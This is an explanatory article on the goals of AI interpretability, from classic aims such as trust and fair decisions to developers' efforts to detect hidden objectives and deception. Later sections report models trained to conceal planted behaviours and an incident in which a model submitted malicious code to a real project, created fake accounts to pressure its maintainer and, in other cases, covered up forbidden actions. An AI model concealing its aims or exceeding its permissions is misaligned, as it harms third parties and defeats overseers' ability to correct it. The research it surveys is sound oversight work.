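# Safety Assurance as a Goal of Interpretability: Hidden Objectives, Worst-Case Claims and Dangerous Capabilities

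## What interpretability is and how its goals can be compared

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to establish what machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) collected the reasons then given for wanting this knowledge: trust, clues about causes, reliable performance in new settings, useful information and fair decisions. Companies that build large AI models have since added their own aims. They want to find objectives that a model follows but does not disclose, make claims that hold for every input rather than only typical ones, and list the dangerous things a model could do. Researchers disagree about whether these newer goals require a deeper kind of understanding than the older ones did, because they disagree about what people can observe inside a model and what they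 can conclude from it.

### Weights, activations and why the numbers are not enough

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding them in a series of layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. A large model has billions of them. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input.

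A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a score for each token that might come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so generating a paragraph takes a hundred runs or more.

A training procedure sets the weights of such a model, adjusting them step by step to improve its predictions. Developers therefore specify how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) contrasts this with the work of McCulloch and Pitts, pioneers of the field, who wrote every connection of their small networks by hand and so could see how the networks worked.

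A network's developer can read all of its weights. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that the weights and the layout of the layers fully specify what the network will do on any input. But this only means that someone can calculate the output for a given input. Reading the weights does not show which inputs would lead to a harmful output, or what any given part of the network is for.

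Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much a language model can learn about a neural network from its weights alone. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 weights each. Opus 5.5 could not run the classifiers. It did well on local arithmetic, and correctly worked out from averages stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. But it was bad at identifying what the weights represented. One network sorted satellite photographs by type of land with 99.57% accuracy, and Opus 5.5 described it as a classifier of animal pictures. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of another network, Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged together, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it had filled in the names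 from the usual order of a famous dataset.

These were mostly single runs with one model, and there is also contrary evidence. Ahmed summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a small network's weights and some labels for its inputs to identify the game the network had learned to play. However, Astra could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with its user) until it could inspect their attention patterns, which show how a running model moves information between words.

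Researchers can also use a network's weights to predict how well it performs without being able to explain how it achieves that performance. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which describes language models trained to read weights, cites work from 2020 that predicted networks' performance almost perfectly from simple statistics of their weights.

### Three kinds of method and one medical question

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a textbook medical case to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one more, the model answered visual disturbances. This is a sensible choice because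 disturbed vision is a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the case description never mentions.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include any reasoning the model writes down, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) also classifies it this way. An investigator could give the model a thousand such cases and have doctors mark the answers, or lower the blood pressure stated in a case and see whether the answer changes. These tests would yield an error rate and a list of the details that affect the answer.

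The investigator could also ask the model for reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku's output included one unprompted, that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia. A rationale like this is a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the answer and need not describe the calculation that produced it. It may still be informative, as in Lipton's example of a diagnosis model that points the doctor to similar past cases without showing how the model works internally.

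Barez and colleagues write a model as a function *f* from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set of outputs. A black-box study observes *f*(*x*) only for the inputs *x* in a finite test set *D*, which is a small part of *X*. Here *D* is the thousand cases, while *X* also includes every patient outside them. Testing on *D* cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers there, even if one relies on sound medical cues and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar patients.

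White-box methods read or change a model's weights or activations, but they don't have to explain how the model works. With the same medical model, an investigator could train a detector on activations from cases with and without preeclampsia, then run it on the new patient. If the detector fired, it would show that information about the condition was present inside the model, whatever the model wrote. A hospital could then send every flagged case to a specialist, but the investigator still would not know how the model got from the symptoms to its question about eyesight.

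A mechanistic explanation fills that gap by describing which internal components compute what, and how they interact to produce the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues attempted one for this case. They trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million components that are easier to interpret than the originals. They then traced which components influenced which others on this one prompt, and grouped those with related meanings.

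The group of components representing preeclampsia received its strongest input from components for pregnancy, followed by those for high blood pressure. It fed into groups representing other symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual problems. Another group represented a competing diagnosis, disorders of the bile system. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia group in the original model, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common sign of bile disorders.

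That last step makes the account more than a plausible story, because the traced diagram predicted the effect of an intervention on the real model. The explanation is still partial, since the stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly and many other medical components were active at the same time. The team also got satisfying insight from its method on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

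Researchers use the word "mechanistic" more or less broadly when describing white-box methods. Barez and colleagues call any analysis mechanistic if it intervenes on a model's internals to establish cause and effect, though they add that changing a behaviour this way is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. In the narrower sense, someone who can steer a model towards a different answer has a white-box method, but has a mechanistic explanation only if they know why the intervention works.

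### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. The training requires labelled examples of that property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

A single neuron (one unit of a layer) usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this by learning to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one property, such as pregnancy. Someone must then work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most, and the list can have gaps that are hard to predict.

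A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, or subtract from them, to change its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made one by taking the difference between the activations behind honest and dishonest responses. Adding it was meant to make a model more candid.

The newest tools translate activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary words. An oracle can fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations, without any outward sign that it has missed something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines this failure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier findings that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low,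 and that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built in a check on whether a text captures an activation. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. On a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. A text can score well and still contain falsehoods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows one that attributes a phrase about a white jacket to a passage that doesn't contain it.

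### Four questions for comparing goals

Interpretability goals can be compared by who needs the answer, because people differ in what they can inspect. A developer has the model's weights and can run any of these tools, while a patient or loan applicant may have only a letter about the decision.

A claim about a model may concern a single decision or the model's tendencies, aims or abilities. Someone might ask why the medical model chose to ask about eyesight, how often it overlooks preeclampsia, whether it is trying to sell a particular drug, or whether it could explain how to poison somebody. Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. For example, a model that has never described a poison may still be able to describe one.

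A claim about a model can cover one case, an average or every case. The traced diagram covers a single prompt. An error rate from a thousand patients is an average that also applies to similar patients. "This model will never recommend a lethal dose" is a worst-case claim because it covers every case. No finite set of good answers can prove it.

*Might the model itself conceal the answer?* Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. At first the models often confessed when asked, but the confession rate fell sharply after the researchers trained them not to confess. Fairly ordinary training produced this concealment, so a model need not be cunning to conceal its behaviour in this way.

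The table applies the questions to an old goal and a new one.

| Question | Explaining a refused loan | Ruling out a concealed aim |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the answer? | The applicant, and a regulator or court if the applicant objects | The developer deciding whether to release the model, and outside evaluators |
| What is the claim about? | One decision | The model's aims |
| One case, an average or every case? | One case | Every case, including rare ones where the aim would show |
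| Might the model conceal the answer? | Hardly, though the lender might | Yes |

Credit scoring shows how modest the first goal can be. Lipton notes that FICO, an American credit-rating company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of factors such as late payments and debt ratio. The calculation in such a simple model can itself serve as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation might be enough for a more complicated model if it meets two conditions that Lipton draws from the European Union's then new rules on automated decisions. It should rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and the applicant should have a way to contest them. If the lender blames three late payments, somebody can run the model again without them and see whether the refusal stands. This black-box test does much to check the explanation of a single decision.

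A single rerun would not show whether the second goal had been met. Suppose the medical model favoured one company's drugs, but only when patients asked about a particular rare illness. A thousand pregnancy cases would not reveal this, and the model would deny it when asked directly if it had been trained to do so. Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic methods matter most for finding intentions hidden from a model's outputs and for showing that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. They also concede that current mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, which weakens any claim that a hidden intention or capability is absent.

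Developers who make such claims are offering assurance, which is a reasoned argument that connects evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the medical model, the claim might be that it suggests safe follow-up questions for pregnant patients when a doctor reviews every answer. The marked test cases are the evidence, and the developers have to show that those cases resemble the clinic's real patients. If the claim is that a model has no concealed aim, the evidence might be a search of its activations that found nothing. The developers then have to show that the search would have found such an aim if there were one. Researchers test this step by planting hidden behaviours in models and counting how many the auditors catch.

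## The classic goals: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions

In 2016 interpretability had no agreed definition, and researchers often called a model interpretable without explaining what they meant or why it mattered. In the purposes that Lipton collected, people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score leaves out something that matters in real use.

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples with known answers, such as hospital records that show which patients died, then scores its predictions on examples held back from training. Computing this score requires only the predictions and the answers, so anyone who also demands an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton gives the example of a hiring program whose owner wants to choose productive employees ethically and legally, but can rarely write ethics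 or law as a quantity for the program to maximise. A good score can also mislead when conditions change between training and use.

Lipton mainly considered supervised learning and deliberately left out systems that learn by acting in an environment. That choice shaped the list of goals.

### Trust and causality

Lipton doubted that trust explained much about why researchers wanted interpretability, though many gave it as their reason. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough. If it means feeling at ease with a model, an explanation might help without serving any other purpose. Trust becomes a separate goal when the test doesn't fully measure the real aim. For example, police forces use models that forecast crime to decide where to send officers. Someone might trust the forecasts but not trust the model to account for racial bias in its training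 data, or for how its own forecasts contribute to over-policing some neighbourhoods.

Lipton also considered trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on where a model makes its mistakes as well as how many it makes. Suppose a doctor and two models each judge the same hundred cases and get five wrong. The first model gets the same five wrong as the doctor, so a hospital loses nothing by letting it decide alone. The second gets five others wrong, all of which the doctor could catch by checking its work, so the hospital has a reason to keep supervising it even though the two models are equally accurate. The hospital can find this difference by comparing the models' answers with the doctor's, without any explanation from either model.

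The second goal is to find clues about causes. A simple regression model might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. The model learns only that the two occur together, and some unrecorded factor could cause both. An interpretation therefore gives scientists a hypothesis, which they still have to test.

Even a model simple enough to read can mislead its readers. In Lipton's example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably people in those groups are more vulnerable to flu and more likely to get vaccinated.

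### Transferability and the pneumonia case

Transferability means that a model keeps working in circumstances unlike those it was trained in. Lipton illustrated it with a medical case that researchers still cite. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

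Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The reason was a rule that another program had learned. This program was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Their risk is actually much higher if they stay out of hospital. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana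 (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Test accuracy could not reveal the danger, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same care. Two probabilities were at stake:

- P(death | patient's features, usual care), which the records measure
- P(death | patient's features, sent home), which the hospital needs for its decision

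Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die under intensive care and 30% would die at home (these figures are invented). A model that predicts 5% will do better on the test than one that predicts 30%, and a larger test set of the same kind would only strengthen that result. The error would appear after the hospital followed the model and sent asthmatic patients home.

The same prediction can therefore be right for one user and dangerous for another. Caruana (2022) wrote in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a later model with the same pattern was correct for health insurers, who want to know what usually happens to such patients, but needed repair before doctors could use it to decide on treatment.

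The researchers read the asthma rule in the simpler program and inferred that the neural networks had learned it too, since they were trained on the same data. Nobody had found the rule inside a network. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar errors they had not noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

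Two decades later Caruana and colleagues applied a more accurate readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each *x*ⱼ is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each function *f*ⱼ is a curve that a doctor can view on a graph, and the last sum covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination. The model had 56 of these terms and scored 0.857 on the test patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

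The asthma pattern was visible on one of the graphs, and an expert could remove or redraw it. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the 1990s team missed this because the older program had learned no rule about chest pain. Reading one model was therefore a poor way to find out everything another might have learned from the same patients.

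Recent evidence supports the inference about the networks. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found that patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and those with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds. The results did not depend on the type of model. In intensive-care records spanning three decades, patients with extremely high blood sodium died less often than patients with moderately high sodium, apparently because doctors treated the extreme cases more aggressively. They concluded that any accurate model trained on those records would have learned this.

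The graph showed doctors what the pneumonia model had learned, and they recognized the error because they already knew that asthma should raise the risk. They could have missed a harmful pattern that matched their expectations. Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the graphs as evidence of causes, since adding or removing another patient variable can change a curve.

### Informativeness and fair decisions

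Informativeness matters when a model is meant to help a person decide, because a correct output may be of little use by itself. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the advice may be good, but without a reason the student cannot combine it with what she knows. A post-hoc explanation can serve this goal.

The last goal is fair and ethical decision-making. Officials already used predictions of whether a person would commit another crime to decide whom to release and whom to detain. Accuracy figures give little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. Some people read the European Union's new rules as granting a right to an explanation. Lipton pointed out that nobody had settled what form the explanation should take, or how to prove that it was correct and not merely appeasing. Few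 researchers had considered how someone might contest a decision.

### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

Lipton distinguished two responses that researchers gave to these demands. One was transparency, or understanding how the model works, which takes several forms. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, or explain each input and weight in plain terms. Someone might also understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models have this last property, unlike deep networks. But when a linear model has thousands of obscure inputs, no one can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time or explain each input and weight plainly, so Lipton rejected the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

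The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which includes verbal reasons, highlighted parts of an image and comparisons with similar cases. People explain their own decisions this way, and listeners find the reasons useful without knowing how the speaker's brain produced them.

The danger is that developers may train a system to give explanations that people like. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another put the strategy into words. The second model had learned from human players' explanations, so it could sound convincing without describing the first model's decisions. Human explanations can mislead too. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when colleges attribute admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership", the word often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

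People may also accept explanations that contain no information, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies. Weller worried that companies could soothe users with equally empty explanations.

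This matters more for some goals than for others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 400 publications and recorded the main audience for each goal. The table combines those audiences with the claims that Lipton's examples would support.

| Goal | Who asks | What claim is supported | Could a post-hoc explanation meet it? |
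|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Experts in the subject, people affected by decisions | The model serves the real aim and makes mistakes people can tolerate | Partly, since it may reassure people without good grounds |
| Causality | Experts, managers, regulators | An association is worth testing as a possible cause | Yes, because an experiment will follow |
| Transferability | Experts, data scientists | The model will still work when conditions change | Sometimes, if it exposes what the model relies on |
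| Informativeness | Everyone | The output helps a person make their own decision | Yes, if the information is true |
| Fair decisions | People affected, regulators | A decision had acceptable grounds, and someone can contest it | Only if it gives the grounds the model really used |

Post-hoc explanations help only partly in assessing transferability, because they can expose one bad shortcut and miss others. Weller gives the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test set. A method that highlights the influential parts of a picture could show that the classifier relied on snow in the background, which would be enough to reject it. But if the highlights had fallen on the animal, the developer would still not know how the classifier used that part of the picture.

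### Objections and additions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should not rely on post-hoc explanations when a decision can do serious harm. In this literature, an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

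An explanation that always predicts a model's output may still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate recidivism. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica's model would then match the scores by using race even though COMPAS does not. This possibility undermines the claim that COMPAS uses race to calculate its scores, but it does not show that the scores' effects are fair.

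Rudin recommends models designed to be readable by people. One such model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin concludes that developers often don't have to give up accuracy for interpretability, and the pneumonia results support this. However, both cases use records that contain meaningful facts, such as a person's age. Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images. But some networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples have come close to ordinary networks in accuracy.

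The objection is strongest for fair decisions, because a defendant needs the actual grounds for a score. It is weaker when someone only wants a lead to investigate. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and identified the type of machine. According to Rudin, even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

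Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept Lipton's goals and added four. They wanted explanations to show whether a model is stable enough to rely on, which they called confidence, and to reveal possible breaches of privacy. They also wanted people without technical training to help improve models, and users to be able to interact with models. Informativeness was the most common goal in the research they surveyed. Trust and causality, though among the most prominent reasons for interpretability, were much less common. They list only nine publications that pursued trust and seven that pursued causality, against 50 for transferability.

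Recent papers still address the older goals. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews mechanistic work and explanations of single predictions, and considers what both imply for trust. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) argues for explanations that support fairness and let people contest decisions, and it distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility.

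### How much safety the older lists contained

Engineers were asking for interpretable networks on safety grounds well before 2016. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, whose most recent references date from 2002, Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to present an assurance argument, which safety engineers call a safety case. One of their criteria was that a network produce no hazardous output, even when its input is faulty. They saw a key problem in the lack of a "white-box view" of a network's behaviour, meaning an understanding of what its parts do. They thought that studying how outputs respond to inputs would not be enough to show that a network computes the intended function.

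Otte's *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2013) stated that safety-related uses in automation and control require a model to be correct for all possible inputs, not just the available data. This worst-case requirement was a reason to want a model that people could interpret. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, drew on Kurd's later work to connect safety and interpretability in a similar way.

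Lipton's list has less about safety, but some of it concerns deliberate attacks. Researchers had found that an accurate image classifier could give the wrong answer after changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice. Borrowers can also mislead a credit-scoring model by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their ratio of debt to available credit without making them more likely to repay. Lipton discusses both under transferability, because good results on ordinary test data do not show how a model will behave when someone is trying to fool it.

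A year later, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave safety its own entry. The paper traced the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. It distinguished this from uncertainty, such as doubt about a missile's position, which engineers can measure and include in their calculations. For a complex task like driving, nobody can list every situation in which the system might fail, run it on every input or recognise every undesirable output. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can at least check whether the reasoning is sound.

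Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people could trust some safety-critical systems without an explanation. They included aircraft collision avoidance because engineers had studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in real use. Weller took a similar position on self-driving cars. Weller listed safety testing as one of eight purposes of transparency, but thought society might reasonably allow a car on the road without fully understanding it if the car passed demanding tests and rarely had accidents.

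These writers did not consider a model that conceals what it is doing. The deception in their examples comes from people, such as a borrower who games a credit score or a company that offers an empty explanation. Lipton comes closest when he warns that a system trained to satisfy its audience may learn to give misleading reasons, but the model in that case has no aim of its own to hide. Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss systems with the wrong objective, such as a clinical program that tries to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Its designers chose that objective, so they can find the mistake by rereading their specification.

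The classic goals only partly covered claims about a whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished understanding a model's general patterns from explaining one decision, and a doctor could inspect all 56 terms of the pneumonia model. But none of Lipton's five goals required showing that something was absent from an entire model. The safety engineers did want guarantees that covered every input, but Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that ordinary networks scatter their behaviour across their weights, which prevents the necessary analysis.

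The older lists also don't include identifying a model's abilities as a goal, because they focus on supervised learning. The pneumonia model only outputs a risk of death, so its developers had no reason to check for other abilities. Developers of general language models have to check because they did not choose each ability individually.

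## How the stated goals moved from users to developers, 2016 to 2026

Most of the people in Lipton's 2016 examples used a model's output, like doctors, or were affected by its decisions, like borrowers. Over the next ten years, developers of large models published their own reasons for wanting to interpret them. These reasons mainly concern whether a model is safe to release.

### A second chance before release

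Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recorded an early version of these reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger wrote the piece after long discussions with Olah, but stressed that it was an interpretation of Olah's views.

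Olah's main reason was that interpretability "gives you a mulligan", which in golf is a free second shot. Developers would use every tool they had to see what a system had learned before releasing it. If it had learned to pursue a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another.

Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague receives only the altered network and has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that tools that could reliably catch such faults would later catch dangerous ones.

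The pneumonia researchers had also wanted to find bad patterns before a hospital used their model, so this aim grew out of an older one. The game added a way to score the search, because the person who alters the network knows exactly what the auditor should find. The pneumonia team could not know how many harmful patterns it had missed.

Olah also wanted developers to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. He compared them to builders who have only made bridges by piling up wood, and so don't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Better tools might also let trainers reward a model for how it reached an answer. Olah and his co-authors had already noted that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the researchers' interface while doing something else underneath.

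Olah's most speculative hope was to use AI as a microscope. Developers would train a model only to make predictions, then read what it had learned and use those insights to guide actions outside the model, either with a person involved or automatically. He doubted that such systems could compete with agents, which act on their own. This aim is the closest to those on Lipton's list, because people would read the model to learn about the world, as scientists looking for causes did.

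All of this depended on understanding networks very thoroughly. Olah thought researchers could in principle translate a network into code that people can read, though it might be as long as the Linux operating system's kernel. He thought most other interpretability research only approximated what a network does in particular cases. He expected networks' concepts to become clearer as models improved, until the models reached roughly human ability and began to use concepts that people would find alien.

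### Situations nobody can simulate

AI safety researchers disagreed about whether they needed that much understanding. In a 2020 online discussion, a sceptic questioned the value of mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a program's internal structure in a way that holds for any input, and gave chess as an example. A human player asked why she moved her queen forward might say that she wanted to attack and planned to bring out her bishop next. A simple chess program could only report that it had analysed 918,912 moves and replies, and that this move minimised its possible loss.

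An advocate of mechanistic transparency conceded that a chess coach would find the human's answer more useful, but replied that the program's answer applies better to other boards and is less likely to have been made up afterward. The advocate also argued that before releasing a system, developers can't know or simulate every situation it will meet. They therefore need some other reason to expect it to behave well, and its internal structure might provide one.

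The sceptic cared most about AI deception, but expected it to arise when an unusual input made a system misbehave. Explaining that single case might expose the deception, whereas a full description of an advanced AI might be too long and complicated for anyone to use.

By 2022, Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, had collected "19 different arguments" in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* for how mechanistic research could reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The first six include finding out whether a model is misaligned (pursuing something its developers did not intend), auditing models, helping people coordinate, and gathering evidence about how AI might become dangerous. The next ten include improving human feedback, using interpretability tools during training, and encouraging a culture in which researchers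 try to understand their models.

Lipton asked why researchers wanted interpretability, while Nanda took reducing the risk of catastrophe as the goal and asked how interpretability could contribute. An explanation for someone refused a loan had no obvious place on a list of answers to Nanda's question, whether or not people still wanted such explanations.

Two proposals from the same year made the developers' aims more demanding. Hubinger distinguished levels of transparency, and researchers at Anthropic suggested listing all of a model's features to check for dangerous ones. Critics soon questioned whether these aims could be achieved. Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list, and Nanda gave feedback on it. Segerie admitted overstating some claims to start a discussion.

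Safety became part of the definition of this line of research. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves distinguish mechanistic interpretability from related approaches by its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and its "strong motivation towards AI safety". Lipton had complained that researchers rarely explained why they wanted interpretability, whereas this definition includes a reason.

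### Deception becomes a target

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a deadline for the safety goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that training could lead AI systems to develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He argued that nobody had solid evidence of this outside experiments because nobody could catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts.

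Amodei described the goal as an equivalent of "a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models, in a passage that the blogger Reece (2025) quoted with approval. He wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most of a model's problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thought people could not stop AI progress but could change the order in which they built things. This helps explain why he set a date, since a scanner would be much less useful if it arrived after the models it was meant to check.

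In Hubinger's account, Olah's second chance would help unless the model was trying to fool the interpretability tools. For Amodei, catching deceptive models was one of the main reasons to build the tools. Hubinger's caveat still applies to this more ambitious goal, because tools that a model can fool may miss the deceptive models they are meant to catch.

In the same month, on 26 April 2025, a broader group of more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from universities, AI companies and government bodies. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's priorities for technical safety research. It focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so.

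Song and colleagues place interpretability under verification, the stage at which developers check whether a system meets its specification. They say interpretability should supply "evidence of system trustworthiness", and that thorough enough mechanistic work could support a safety case, the kind of argument Kurd and Kelly wanted for neural networks two decades earlier. But Song and colleagues also want mechanistic methods to become better than black-box ones at finding and fixing flaws, so they do not treat understanding as enough by itself.

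In most of his examples, Lipton treated trust as a question of when a person would be comfortable relying on a model or handing over control. The Singapore group instead asked what evidence would show that a model deserves such reliance. A reassuring explanation could produce trust in Lipton's weakest sense, but it would not count as verification.

Song and colleagues also address the older question in the same document, under the name "explainability". They use the term for methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular features of its input. They consider these methods useful for diagnosing errors and deciding who is accountable when a system fails, but warn that current tools are often unreliable.

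### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was giving more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote.

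One of the Anthropic team's new aims is to monitor misalignment that a model does not put into words. Developers can already read what a model writes while it works through a problem, but Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team wants to inspect activations directly to catch misbehaviour as it happens, during training and after release.

Another aim is to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team has helped investigate several such incidents, including one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

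The institute described that incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute tested whether the model attacked because it thought the target was fictional. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the rate of attacks did not fall. This black-box experiment counts against one possible cause but doesn't reveal what did cause the attack. Lindsey argues that investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decision, and that interpretability is suited to such questions.

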